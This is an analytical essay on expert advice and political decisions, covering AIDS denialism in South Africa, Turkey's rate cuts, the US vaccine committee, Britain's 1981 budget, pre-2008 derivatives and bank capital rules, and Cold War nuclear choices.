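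The result depends mainly on the assumed maximum of 50 percent. Botswana and Namibia, neighbors with epidemics of similar scale, had reached 85 and 71 percent by 2005, and the authors deliberately chose a lower figure for South Africa. With a maximum of 40 percent, the estimate falls to about 227,000 deaths, and with 70 percent it rises to about 503,000.

Botswana may be a poor guide, because it had fewer than two million people and generous foreign aid, while South Africa had more than 45 million people and many weak rural clinics. The method also attributes the whole gap to the country's leaders. "Lives lost" is a loose description, because treatment would have given these patients several more years on average, and many would have died of AIDS later. On the other hand, the estimate is too low in one respect, because it leaves out the infections that treatment would have prevented by making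 patients less contagious.

The economist Nicoli Nattrass compared the rest of the country with the Western Cape, a province that defied national policy and supplied the drugs. According to AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths*, she estimated that the other provinces could have prevented 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007 by matching it. The Western Cape had better clinics than most provinces, so this estimate too may be somewhat high. A later model, in *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, found that treatment prevented 1.72 million adult deaths by 2014 and could have prevented 2.20 million with a swift start and high uptake. That gap of 480,000 includes delays after Mbeki left office in 2008. Even if weak clinics explain half of the gap that Chigwedere and colleagues found, about 167,000 deaths are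 still attributable to the policy.

### Turkey's interest-rate cuts

When inflation is high, central banks normally raise interest rates. Borrowing then costs more, so people and firms spend less, and savers have more reason to keep their money in the local currency. Economists cannot run trials on whole countries, and their record before the 2008 financial crisis gave leaders some reason to distrust them. But dozens of countries had tested whether raising rates lowers inflation, including the United States, where very high rates in the early 1980s brought inflation down and caused a deep recession.

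President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan believed that high interest rates cause inflation, arguing that businesses pass the cost of interest on to customers. Economists accept that this happens, but most find that higher rates lower inflation by a larger amount, because they reduce spending and support the currency. Erdoğan also appealed to the Islamic prohibition of usury. In late 2021 his government also argued that cheap loans would increase investment, a cheaper lira would help exporters, and the resulting trade surplus would stabilize the lira and bring inflation down.

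Erdoğan removed officials who resisted lower interest rates. Between July 2019 and March 2021 he dismissed three central bank governors. He dismissed the third, Naci Ağbal, two days after Ağbal raised the main rate to 19 percent. Ağbal's replacement, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, cut the rate to 14 percent between September and December 2021 and to 8.5 percent by February 2023.

A dollar cost about 8 lira at the start of September 2021 and briefly more than 18 on December 20. The government then stopped the panic by promising to compensate people who kept their savings in lira if the currency fell by more than the interest they earned. That promise later cost the state and the central bank many billions of dollars. Official inflation rose from just under 20 percent in September 2021 to 36 percent in December and 85.5 percent in October 2022, when a group of independent Turkish economists estimated it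 at 185 percent. Someone who saved 100 lira in October 2021 at the policy rate of 16 percent had 116 lira a year later, which by the official figures bought only what 63 lira had bought before.

The lira's collapse and the first jump in Turkish prices came before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The invasion then raised energy prices everywhere, and Turkey imports most of its energy, but inflation in the euro area peaked at only 10.6 percent. The government expected a cheaper lira to produce a trade surplus. But Turkish factories buy fuel and parts in dollars, so a cheaper lira raised their costs, and the country's deficit with the rest of the world grew to more than $45 billion in 2022.

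The policy did help some people. The economy grew by more than 5 percent in 2022, unemployment fell, and inflation reduced the real value of fixed-rate debts. A government may prefer growth to stable prices, but Erdoğan's promise that lower rates would bring lower inflation was a factual claim, and it proved wrong.

Erdoğan changed course after winning re-election in May 2023. His new finance minister, Mehmet Şimşek, promised a return to "rational" policy, and the central bank, under another new governor, raised the rate from 8.5 percent to 15 percent in June and to 50 percent by March 2024. Inflation still climbed to 75 percent in May 2024 before falling to about 31 percent at the end of 2025. The government had raised taxes and let the lira fall after propping it up before the election, and the higher rates took a year or so to work. This is a more likely explanation for the initial rise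 than the old policy's premise that higher rates raise prices. Turkey at least got new inflation figures every month, but Erdoğan took 21 months to act on them, and did so only after an election.

### The US vaccine committee since 2025

On June 9, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the panel that had discussed swine flu in March 1976. Its recommendations normally become official policy once the CDC's director accepts them, and many state and federal laws refer to them.

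Kennedy explained the decision in the Wall Street Journal, writing that conflicts of interest had made the committee a "rubber stamp" for vaccines. He cited a House investigation from 2000, which found that four of the eight members who voted on the rotavirus vaccine Rotashield in 1997 had financial ties to companies developing rival products. Manufacturers later withdrew Rotashield because of severe side effects. He also cited a 2009 inspector general's report that found omissions on 97 percent of members' disclosure forms. HHS (2025) gave as a second reason that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, which would have prevented the new administration from choosing a majority until 2028.

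Conflicts of interest were common in 2000 but rare by the time Kennedy acted. *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025) reports that the average share of members disclosing a conflict at each voting meeting fell from 42.8 percent in 2000 to 5.0 percent in 2024. Most of these conflicts were research funding, and since 2016 consulting fees and stock have each affected less than 1 percent of members. According to Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted*, one of the 17 people Kennedy dismissed had reported potential conflicts, and she had stayed out of decisions related to her research. These figures depend on what members disclosed, so they cannot rule out hidden ties. The claim that the committee never recommended against a vaccine is wrong, because it withdrew its recommendation of Rotashield in 1999 and in 2016 advised against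 a nasal-spray flu vaccine that had worked poorly.

Kennedy's more serious argument is that most members of the vaccine advisory committee were honest but shared "industry-aligned incentives and paradigms." That would make their judgments correlated, a claim that can't be rebutted with disclosure forms. To address this, he could have added members from other fields or asked experts in countries with different incentives to review the evidence. Instead he replaced everyone, which also removed the people best able to point out mistakes in the new members' reasoning.

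The new committee stopped recommending COVID-19 vaccines for everyone and the hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn, leaving both decisions to patients or parents and their doctors. In January 2026 the CDC reduced the list of vaccines it recommended for all children, mostly without consulting the committee (Congressional Research Service, *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026*, 2026). The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On March 16 federal judge Brian Murphy suspended the January schedule, the committee's votes and the appointments of 13 members. He found that Kennedy had broken a law requiring advisory committees to be balanced and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people.

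The administration appealed only the ruling on the appointments, as Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*. At the hearing in October, some appeals judges doubted that Murphy had justified blocking the members. The committee had not met since his order.

President Trump then bypassed the committee with an August 2026 order, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans*, which recommends vaccines against 11 diseases for all children. The previous number was 17, according to AONL's *President's Executive Order seeks to overhaul childhood vaccines*. The order also calls for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots once they are available, though Merck said that bringing them to market could take up to ten years. The order's main argument is that the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than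 any comparable country.

That argument has some force for vaccines on which national panels disagree. Denmark, for example, does not vaccinate every newborn against hepatitis B, but it tests nearly all pregnant women and reliably follows up on those who are infected, which the American system does less well. National schedules also differ partly because countries make different judgments about cost and how much illness to tolerate. The consensus on measles vaccination is far stronger, and the order still recommends the measles vaccine for all children.

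### What the vaccination figures can and cannot show

Measles has come back during these changes. *Measles Update* (Parkinson, 2026) reports 2,289 cases in the United States in 2025 and 6,039 by November 24, 2026, with nine deaths in 2026. In November, the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the measles elimination status that the United States had held since 2000.

Vaccination rates had been falling for years, however. The share of kindergartners with both doses of the measles vaccine fell from 95.2 percent in 2019–20 to 92.4 percent in 2025–26, according to Georgetown CCF's *New CDC data shows increase in vaccine exemptions and less vaccine coverage* (2026). A drop of under three points matters because measles is so contagious. Suppose each patient would infect 12 others if nobody were immune, and two doses protect 97 percent of people. At 95.2 percent coverage, about 8 percent of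 children are susceptible, so each case leads to 0.9 new ones and outbreaks die out. At 92.4 percent, about 10 percent are susceptible, so each case leads to 1.2 new ones and outbreaks grow. Real outbreaks don't follow this calculation exactly, because unvaccinated families often live near one another and most adults are immune.

Kennedy's dismissal of the committee cannot explain most of that decline. Children who started kindergarten in 2025 were due for their first measles shot around 2021, and most were due for their second before he dismissed the committee in June 2025. The large Texas outbreak began before Kennedy took office, and Canada lost its own elimination status in 2025 without any similar change in policy. The American Hospital Association's *CDC reports increase in kindergarten vaccine exemptions* shows that the share of kindergartners with an exemption from at least one vaccine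 rose from 3.6 to 4.2 percent from one school year to the next. The CDC (2026) said overall vaccination rates had "remained high," with a decline of 0.1 percent.

The effects of the new policy will take longer to appear. Babies born in late 2025, when the committee changed the hepatitis B advice, will start kindergarten around 2031. An infant infected at birth usually carries the virus for life but may not develop liver disease for decades. Researchers may also struggle to separate the effects of the advice from those of Kennedy's public statements about vaccines, which parents heard whether or not a court had suspended the schedule. States set school vaccination requirements, so the August order could matter a great deal in some states and very little in others. Comparing those states may eventually provide the best evidence.

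### The 364 economists and Britain's 1981 budget

Margaret Thatcher's government overrode economists in 1981, and people still disagree about who was right. Britain was in a deep recession, with high inflation and more than two million unemployed. In March her chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, raised taxes by about £4 billion, or about 1.5 percent of national income, to reduce government borrowing. Standard economics at the time advised the opposite in a recession. At the end of the month, The Times published a letter from 364 university economists, organized by Frank Hahn and Robert Neild of Cambridge. The signatories wrote that the government's policies would "deepen the depression" and had no basis in economic theory or supporting evidence.

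Output began growing again within months, and inflation fell from about 12 percent in 1981 to under 5 percent in 1983. Thatcher's supporters have cited the letter ever since as proof that a large group of experts can be wrong. They credit the recovery to lower borrowing, which they say allowed lower interest rates, and Howe did cut the main rate from 14 to 12 percent in the same budget. But rates had risen to about 16 percent by the autumn, which weakens this explanation.

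The signatories' defenders point to unemployment, which passed three million in early 1982 and stayed near that level until about 1987. In a 2006 collection from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, the economist Stephen Nickell argued that the budget had been too harsh and that the economy ran well below its capacity for years. On this view, the recovery came from a sharp fall in the pound and would have been faster without the tax rises. Inflation was also falling in other rich countries, so the budget does not fully explain its fall in Britain.

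The signatures were weaker evidence than their number suggested. Only economists who agreed with the letter signed it, and most of them had learned the same Keynesian models, which gave little weight to the effect of government borrowing on interest rates and confidence. Thatcher also had economists on her side, including her adviser Alan Walters. Professional opinion was shifting during those years, so this was never a mature consensus like the one on HIV.

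The letter also gave no figures or dates. "Deepen the depression" could mean that output would fall further or that unemployment would keep rising, and only the second happened. If the economists had forecast output and unemployment for 1982 and 1983, both with and without the tax rises, readers could have checked the forecast with the tax rises against what happened. The forecast without them would have remained a matter of argument, because no part of Britain kept the old taxes and could serve as a comparison, as the Western Cape did in South Africa.

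## Derivatives and bank capital before the 2008 crisis

Thatcher and Erdoğan overrode economists, but in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis governments deferred to experts who believed that large financial firms could manage their own risks. In 2000 the US Congress exempted the fast-growing market in over-the-counter derivatives from most oversight, and banking regulators in many countries agreed to let the biggest banks calculate how much capital they needed to absorb losses. A few people objected, and some of their reasons have held up well.

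### How derivatives work

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat or an interest rate. Suppose a company has borrowed $100 million at a rate that moves with the market and worries that rates will rise. It can enter an interest rate swap, in which it pays a bank a fixed 5 percent a year on $100 million and the bank pays it the market rate. If the market rate rises to 7 percent, the bank owes the company a net $2 million a year, which covers the extra interest on the loan. If the rate falls to 3 percent, the company owes the bank $2 million a year. The swap's $100 million, known as the notional amount, never changes hands, so notional totals greatly overstate the money at risk.

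Some derivatives trade on exchanges, which publish prices and collect deposits from both sides. Over-the-counter derivatives are private contracts between two parties. They can fit a firm's needs exactly, but each party depends on the other's ability to pay, and outsiders cannot see how much either party owes to others. Since one side's loss is the other's gain, the main danger to the wider system is that the losing side cannot pay.

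### Brooksley Born's questions

In 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small federal agency, regulated the exchanges but had exempted most swaps from its rules. On May 7 its head, Brooksley Born, issued *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), which asked whether the exemptions still made sense. It put the main interest rate and currency contracts at $28.7 trillion in notional terms, two and a half times the figure at the end of 1994, with a market value of perhaps $860 billion. It also cited 360 substantial losses among users of derivatives. The agency asked whether dealers should have to register, hold capital or report their trades. It said it had "no preconceived result in mind" and would also consider loosening its rules. Existing exemptions stayed in force, and any new restrictions would apply only to new contracts.

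The same day, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), publicly objected. Their *Joint Statement* (1998) expressed "grave concerns" and questioned whether the CFTC had authority over the market. They and Rubin's deputy, Lawrence Summers, had already pressed Born in person in April, according to meeting notes described in *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, by the government watchdog group POGO.

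Their legal argument had some substance. The law required futures contracts to trade on an exchange, and the CFTC could regulate swaps only by treating them as futures or options. Asking whether to regulate swaps might therefore suggest that trillions of dollars of private contracts were illegal, and a party losing money on one might use that as an excuse not to pay. In July the Treasury Department told Congress that earlier doubts of this kind had driven swap business offshore. Its evidence was a statement by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, which represented the dealers the CFTC might regulate.

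In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund, nearly collapsed. It had more than $1 trillion in notional derivatives and $125 billion of securities on less than $5 billion of capital, and neither regulators nor the banks it traded with knew the full extent of its positions. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for 14 large dealers to rescue it. Greenspan testified that the fund's failure could have hurt firms with no direct connection to it. Weeks later, Congress froze the CFTC's power to write new rules for swaps.

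Brooksley Born left as chair of the CFTC in 1999. That November a working group of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, under its new chairman, recommended that Congress exempt most over-the-counter derivatives. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2000, Senator Richard Lugar presented the recommendations as "unanimous findings," but the group was unanimous because Born, the main dissenter, had left. In December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which removed most over-the-counter derivatives from CFTC and SEC oversight and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to them.

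### AIG and the dispute over derivatives

The over-the-counter derivatives market grew from $95 trillion in notional terms at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008. Credit default swaps, still rare in 1998, grew fastest. The buyer of such a swap pays a regular fee, and the seller promises to cover the loss if a particular bond or loan defaults. The swap resembles insurance, but the buyer need not own the bond or loan, and no regulator required the seller to set money aside for claims.

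American International Group (AIG), the largest US insurer, sold protection on about $79 billion of securities backed largely by home loans. Many of its contracts let buyers demand cash if the securities lost value or AIG's own credit rating fell. In September 2008 both happened, AIG ran out of cash, and the Federal Reserve lent it money. The government eventually committed more than $180 billion, which it later recovered. Derivatives were not AIG's only problem, because it had also lent out securities and invested the cash it received in mortgage bonds.

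Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 to investigate the causes of the crisis. In *Securitization and Derivatives*, a chapter of its 2011 report, the commission's majority traced the market's growth to Born's defeat and called the 2000 law "a key turning point" on the way to the crisis. In its view, credit default swaps encouraged investors to buy risky mortgage securities, allowed several bets on the same mortgages, and left firms unsure who would fail if AIG did.

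Only the six Democratic appointees endorsed that report. Keith Hennessey and two other Republican appointees rejected explanations based on any single cause, including unregulated derivatives, and pointed to similar failures in other countries (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey*, 2011). The fourth Republican appointee, Peter Wallison, blamed federal housing policy for the fall in lending standards. A Cato Institute paper attributes most of the losses to ordinary borrowing and investments in mortgages.

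The dissenters are probably right that there would have been a severe crisis even without derivatives. Lenders had made millions of loans that borrowers could not repay, and banks had bought the resulting securities with borrowed money. The majority's case is strongest on AIG, since a rule requiring it to set aside cash for every swap would have made that business much smaller. No one can know whether Born's agency would have written such a rule in time. Credit default swaps were a tiny part of the market when she asked her questions, and her release did not single them out.

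### Two economists who saw trouble coming

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005) at a conference of central bankers on Greenspan's legacy in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He accepted that new instruments had made borrowing cheaper and spread risk more widely, but argued that the way firms paid the people who took the risks had made finance more dangerous.

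Bankers in the 1950s earned fairly fixed salaries and had little reason to gamble. Modern investment managers earned more when they beat their rivals, so they had an incentive to take risks that investors could not see. Tail risks, which pay well most of the time and occasionally cause a huge loss, are the easiest to hide. Suppose a bet earns an extra $2 million in 19 years out of 20 and loses $50 million in the remaining year. It loses $12 million over the 20 years, but its manager looks skillful and collects a bonus in 19 of them. AIG's credit default swaps had this pattern.

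Managers also had reason to copy one another, because a manager who lost money when everyone else did was unlikely to be fired. When banks sold risks, they kept the most complicated parts. Rajan concluded that the system might face a greater, though still small, chance of a "catastrophic meltdown." He proposed making managers keep some of their own money in the funds they ran. He also argued, in line with the cost-loss rule, that precautions might be worthwhile before anyone had measured the danger.

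Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, replied the same day. His *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005) defended what he called the "Greenspan doctrine," that firms protecting their own interests usually control risk better than regulators can. He noted that output and inflation had become steadier over twenty years, and that lenders had come through the stock market fall of 2001 to 2003 in good shape. He expected employers to stop managers from endangering their firms' reputations. He also made the fair point that Japan, which still relied on traditional banks, had suffered the worst financial troubles of any rich country in recent years.

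The years of calm were weak evidence against Rajan's argument. If the risk of a meltdown had doubled from 2 to 4 percent a year, the chance of getting through ten years without one would have fallen only from 82 to 66 percent. Kohn treated the absence of disaster as a sign of safety, but a financial system with a hidden tail risk also looks safe until disaster strikes.

According to The Week's *How an Indian predicted at Jackson Hole a future danger the world* (2026), most of the audience politely dismissed Rajan, and Summers reportedly called his warnings misguided or Luddite. The title gives Rajan slightly too much credit. He described a weakness in the system but gave no date and did not predict that American mortgages would set off the crisis.

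Robert Shiller, a Yale economist who studied the psychology of markets, was eventually more specific about housing. He sat on a panel that advised the president of the New York Federal Reserve from 1990 to 2004. After the crash, he admitted in *Challenging the Crowd in Whispers, Not Shouts* (2008) that he had warned the panel about bubbles "very gently," because he feared that other members would ostracize him or that he would lose his place. He compared this to groupthink, the tendency of panel members to hide doubts that might cost them influence. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Cult of Experts* (2009) overstates his silence by reporting that he "kept quiet." Still, the panel would have seemed more united than it was, as did the experts who raised their hands for President Ford.

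Shiller spoke more plainly after he left. In a 2005 book he warned that falling house prices could bankrupt financial institutions and cause a worldwide recession. He also urged two banking regulators to make lenders check that loans suited their borrowers. Officials told him, in effect, that they knew a bubble was possible but weren't taking such concerns seriously. They could have checked his track record, since the first edition of the same book had warned about stock prices in March 2000, the month the market peaked.

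### How banks came to set their own capital

A bank's capital is roughly the money its owners stand to lose before depositors and other lenders do. If a bank holds $100 of loans, funded by $4 of capital and $96 of borrowing, a 4 percent fall in the value of the loans wipes out the capital. Bankers dislike holding much capital because holding less raises the owners' return in good years.

In 1988 regulators from the main banking countries, meeting in Basel, Switzerland, agreed that banks should hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. A loan to a company counted in full, so $100 of such loans required $8 of capital. A typical home mortgage counted at half its value and required $4. There were only five weights, so a banker could calculate the requirement by hand. But the rules were crude. A loan to a giant company and a loan to a struggling one required the same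 capital, so a bank could raise its profits by lending to the riskier borrower without having to hold more capital.

Regulators responded by giving banks' own estimates a larger role. From 1996 they let banks use internal models to set capital for the securities they traded. Basel II, agreed in 2004, extended this approach to loans. A bank that used its own estimates for mortgages would work out the requirement in four steps:

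1. It sorted its mortgages into groups of similar risk and estimated from past records what share of each group would default in an average year.
2. It estimated how much of the loan it would lose on each default after selling the house.
3. It put these figures into a formula supplied by the regulators, which calculated how many borrowers would default in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand years.
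4. It subtracted the losses it expected in an average year, which interest and reserves should cover, and held capital against the rest.

Suppose a bank estimates that 1 percent of its borrowers will default in an average year and that it will lose 20 percent of each defaulted loan. The formula raises the default rate to 11 percent for the terrible year, so the bank would lose $2.20 on every $100 of mortgages. It needs capital for the $2.00 above its average loss of 20 cents, plus a 6 percent safety margin that regulators added. The total is about $2.10, roughly half the 1988 requirement. If the bank halves its estimate of defaults to 0.5 percent, the capital it needs falls by almost 40 percent, to about $1.30, even though its borrowers have not changed.

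The formula's estimate of a once-in-a-thousand-years loss was therefore only as reliable as the ordinary default rate that went into it. Haldane and Madouros (2012) observed in *The dog and the frisbee* that models of loan losses typically drew on 20 to 30 years of data, barely one cycle of crisis and recovery, and models of trading losses on less than five years. A large bank's trading model might also track several thousand prices and rates, and the bank had to estimate how each moved with every other. With 2,000 of them, it had to estimate about two million relationships from less than five years of data.

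Banks could also benefit from low estimates. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2012), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, found signs that some had manipulated these estimates. Basel II cannot explain the losses of American commercial banks, because they had not yet adopted it when the crisis began. But they did use their own models to calculate capital for trading, and in 2004 the SEC offered large investment banks, including Lehman Brothers, a similar method.

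### Haldane's test

Andrew Haldane, the Bank of England's director for financial stability, brought the question back to Jackson Hole in 2012. He and his colleague Vasileios Madouros asked whether the elaborate calculations had identified the weak banks better than the leverage ratio, a much simpler measure that divides capital by total assets and ignores how risky each asset is.

In a sample of about 100 banks worldwide that had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, 37 later failed or needed government help. The risk-weighted ratios of the failed banks and the survivors did not differ significantly, so the regulators' main measure of safety was almost useless for predicting which banks would fail. The failed banks' leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a difference that would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

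The result reversed when Haldane and Madouros examined about 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed. The risk-weighted ratio was a significant predictor of failure and the leverage ratio was not. One possible reason is that American regulators already enforced a minimum leverage ratio, and a bank that can't borrow more may buy riskier assets instead. Any simple measure could lose some of its value in the same way once regulators enforce it. Another possible reason is that small banks' loans are easier to assess.

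Haldane and Madouros also tested how much data a complicated model needs. They predicted failures among the American banks using several indicators, then using only one. When they fitted the models to 100 banks, the complicated model did worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks, it did better than that assumption but still worse than a single measure of how much cash and easily sold assets a bank held.

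The result for large banks rests on one crisis, in which the 37 banks ran into trouble for related reasons, so it is weaker evidence than 37 independent failures would be. Governments also chose which banks to rescue. But later studies are consistent with the result. Aikman and colleagues found that simple indicators often beat complex ones among large banks. Yang, in *Predicting bank failures*, studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios helped predict failures of small ones. Regulators have since kept the risk weights and added a minimum leverage ratio, which seems sensible because each ratio catches risks that the other misses.

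### What Congress could have noticed

Haldane's results and Rajan's warning came too late to use in 2000, but Congress could have more closely scrutinized the experts who told it that derivatives needed no more oversight.

Greenspan, Rubin and Summers had enormous prestige. In February 1999 Time magazine put them on its cover as "The Committee to Save the World" for their handling of financial crises abroad. But Greenspan's reputation came mainly from setting interest rates during a long expansion, which is a different skill from judging whether derivatives dealers could pay their debts. His testimony also gave Congress a reason to press him. He had argued that contracts between professionals needed no regulation because professionals can look after themselves, but after the hedge fund's rescue he acknowledged that such contracts could harm firms that had never signed them.

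The fund's models had badly underestimated how much it could lose, even though its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who had won the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on pricing derivatives. Other firms used similar methods on the same recent prices, so their judgments were correlated, and the market was barely twenty years old and had not yet been through a deep recession. GAO (1994), a report by Congress's auditors, had already warned that the sudden failure of one large dealer could endanger the others.

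Much of what officials knew about the market came from the dealers, because nobody else had the data. That was a reason to collect more. After the crisis, Rubin told the inquiry commission that he had personally agreed with Born's views and that the industry's opposition had been insurmountable. He had an obvious motive to remember it that way. If his account is true, Congress mistook a political judgment about what the industry would accept for expert opinion about risk.

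Legal certainty and oversight were also separate questions, much as making the swine flu vaccine and giving it to people had been in 1976. Congress could have declared existing swaps enforceable, which would have met the strongest objection to Born's release, while still letting her agency require dealers to report what they owed one another.

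## Presidents and their nuclear advisers: the hydrogen bomb and the Cuban missile crisis

Congress followed the most prestigious experts on derivatives in 2000, but two Cold War presidents overrode their expert advisers on nuclear weapons. Harry Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 although his senior scientific advisers opposed it, and John F. Kennedy refused in 1962 to launch the attack on Cuba that his military chiefs wanted. Neither president faced a mature consensus, because nobody had yet built a hydrogen bomb or attacked another country's nuclear missiles, and much of the advice depended on guesses about what the Soviets would do.

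### What the scientists told Truman

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials had expected. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of US nuclear weapons, then asked its scientific advisers whether to start an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super," a much more powerful weapon. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms such as plutonium. The hydrogen bomb would use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its atoms fused.

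J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the advisers. Eight of the nine met on October 29 and 30, and none supported the project. Their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) combined technical estimates with strategic and moral judgments.

The members thought that only a full test could show whether a design worked, but that a concerted effort had a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. Once it worked, adding cheap deuterium would make it as powerful as anyone wanted. A bomb that an aircraft could carry might devastate hundreds of square miles. These estimates weakened the members' case against the weapon by making it sound achievable, which is a reason to believe that their moral views had not distorted their technical judgment.

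The majority of six wrote that the Soviet Union might well not have a hydrogen bomb within a decade, that an American program would not deter it from trying, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. They also objected morally that a weapon with no upper limit on its power could serve only to kill civilians on a vast scale and might become "a weapon of genocide." They concluded that nobody should ever produce it. The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it.

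The committee's majority opposed the hydrogen bomb program itself, though people often remember the committee as opposing only a crash program. At a security hearing in 1954, a lawyer asked Oppenheimer whether the majority had meant only a crash program. He replied, "No. It opposed the program," according to Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*. The members were not against nuclear weapons in general, and their report urged the commission to study making more plutonium and uranium for bombs and to develop atomic weapons for the battlefield.

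### Truman's decision

Truman also had experts on the other side. Edward Teller and several other leading physicists lobbied for the bomb, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted it. Glenn Seaborg, the adviser who missed the meeting, had written to Oppenheimer that, to his regret, he could not conclude that the country should hold back. Three of the five atomic energy commissioners were opposed, but all five told Truman, in a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*, that the commission could not make the final decision itself. They were right, because how much destructive power a country should own is a question of value.

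On January 31, 1950, Truman announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that the Atomic Energy Commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons," including the hydrogen bomb. Formally, he had ordered it only to find out whether the weapon was feasible. In a passage quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, his advisers had raised the question of whether a feasibility program might prejudge the larger decisions that would follow a successful test. It probably would, because the only way to prove that a hydrogen bomb was feasible was to build one and set it off. Truman could not stop halfway, as Ford could have in 1976 by making the swine flu vaccine without injecting anyone. By March Truman had ordered preparations for production, although in August scientists at Los Alamos still could not say, in *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950),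 whether any such weapon would work.

### Whether Truman was right

The best evidence for Truman's decision is the pace of the Soviet program. Soviet physicists were already working on fusion weapons before he decided. In 1949 the committee had doubted that they could build a hydrogen bomb within ten years. They tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The United States had exploded its first in November 1952. If the United States had followed the majority's advice and never built one, the Soviet Union would probably have been the only country with hydrogen bombs by the mid-1950s. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapons and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

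By contrast, Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee had been basically correct. The United States had about 300 atomic bombs in 1950, and the Soviet Union had about five. In November 1952 the Americans tested an atomic bomb of 500 kilotons, more than 30 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. York argued that with weapons like these, the United States could have waited for the Soviet Union to test a hydrogen bomb and still caught up before the delay mattered.

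York's argument supports waiting, but not the majority's view that the weapon should never exist, so it fits Fermi and Rabi's proposal better. They thought other countries could probably detect a test, and the whole committee agreed that nobody could be sure of a design without testing it. A mutual promise not to test would therefore have been fairly easy to check, even without inspectors. Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example, and Sakharov's account suggests that the offer would have failed. But making the offer would have risked little. The design the committee had considered never worked, and Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam did not find one that did until early 1951. Truman could have spent 1950 negotiating while the calculations went on, so even a small chance of success would have justified trying.

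In 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges. Other scientists with doubts about a weapon could see that they might be punished for voicing them.

### What Kennedy learned at the Bay of Pigs

On April 17, 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) landed at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba, hoping to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within two days, killing about 100 and capturing most of the others. Kennedy, three months into his presidency, had disliked the plan but let the people who designed it be its main judges. After each meeting Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, took back the only copies of the papers, according to American Heritage. The Joint Chiefs had reviewed an early version and given it a "fair chance" of success. The general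 who led that review later said he had meant about 30 percent, but the report did not include the number.

After the landing, Kennedy replaced the CIA's director and two of his deputies, and he trusted the military much less. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who had worked for him, told Time that "Kennedy had contempt for the Joint Chiefs." The psychologist Irving Janis made the episode his leading example of groupthink. *GROUPTHINK* begins with Kennedy's question, "How could we have been so stupid?"

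In the missile crisis the next year, Kennedy took advice differently. His advisers divided into teams that prepared rival plans, one for a blockade and one for an attack. He brought in people from outside the government, including Acheson, a former secretary of state, and specialists who knew the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. He also stayed away from some meetings, and Robert Kennedy, his brother and attorney general, later said this was meant to let people speak freely. He was away on October 19, when the teams formed, partly because he was keeping to a published schedule of speeches in the Midwest so that reporters would not suspect a crisis.

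### The chiefs and the blockade

On October 16, 1962, Kennedy learned that a U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. A month earlier, the CIA had assured him that such a deployment would be contrary to Soviet practice, though the first missiles had already arrived in Cuba. The Joint Chiefs of Staff met on the morning of October 19 and agreed to recommend a surprise air attack on a wide range of targets along with a complete blockade. According to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19*, the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force also wanted to invade, while Maxwell Taylor, their chairman, was willing only to prepare for an invasion.

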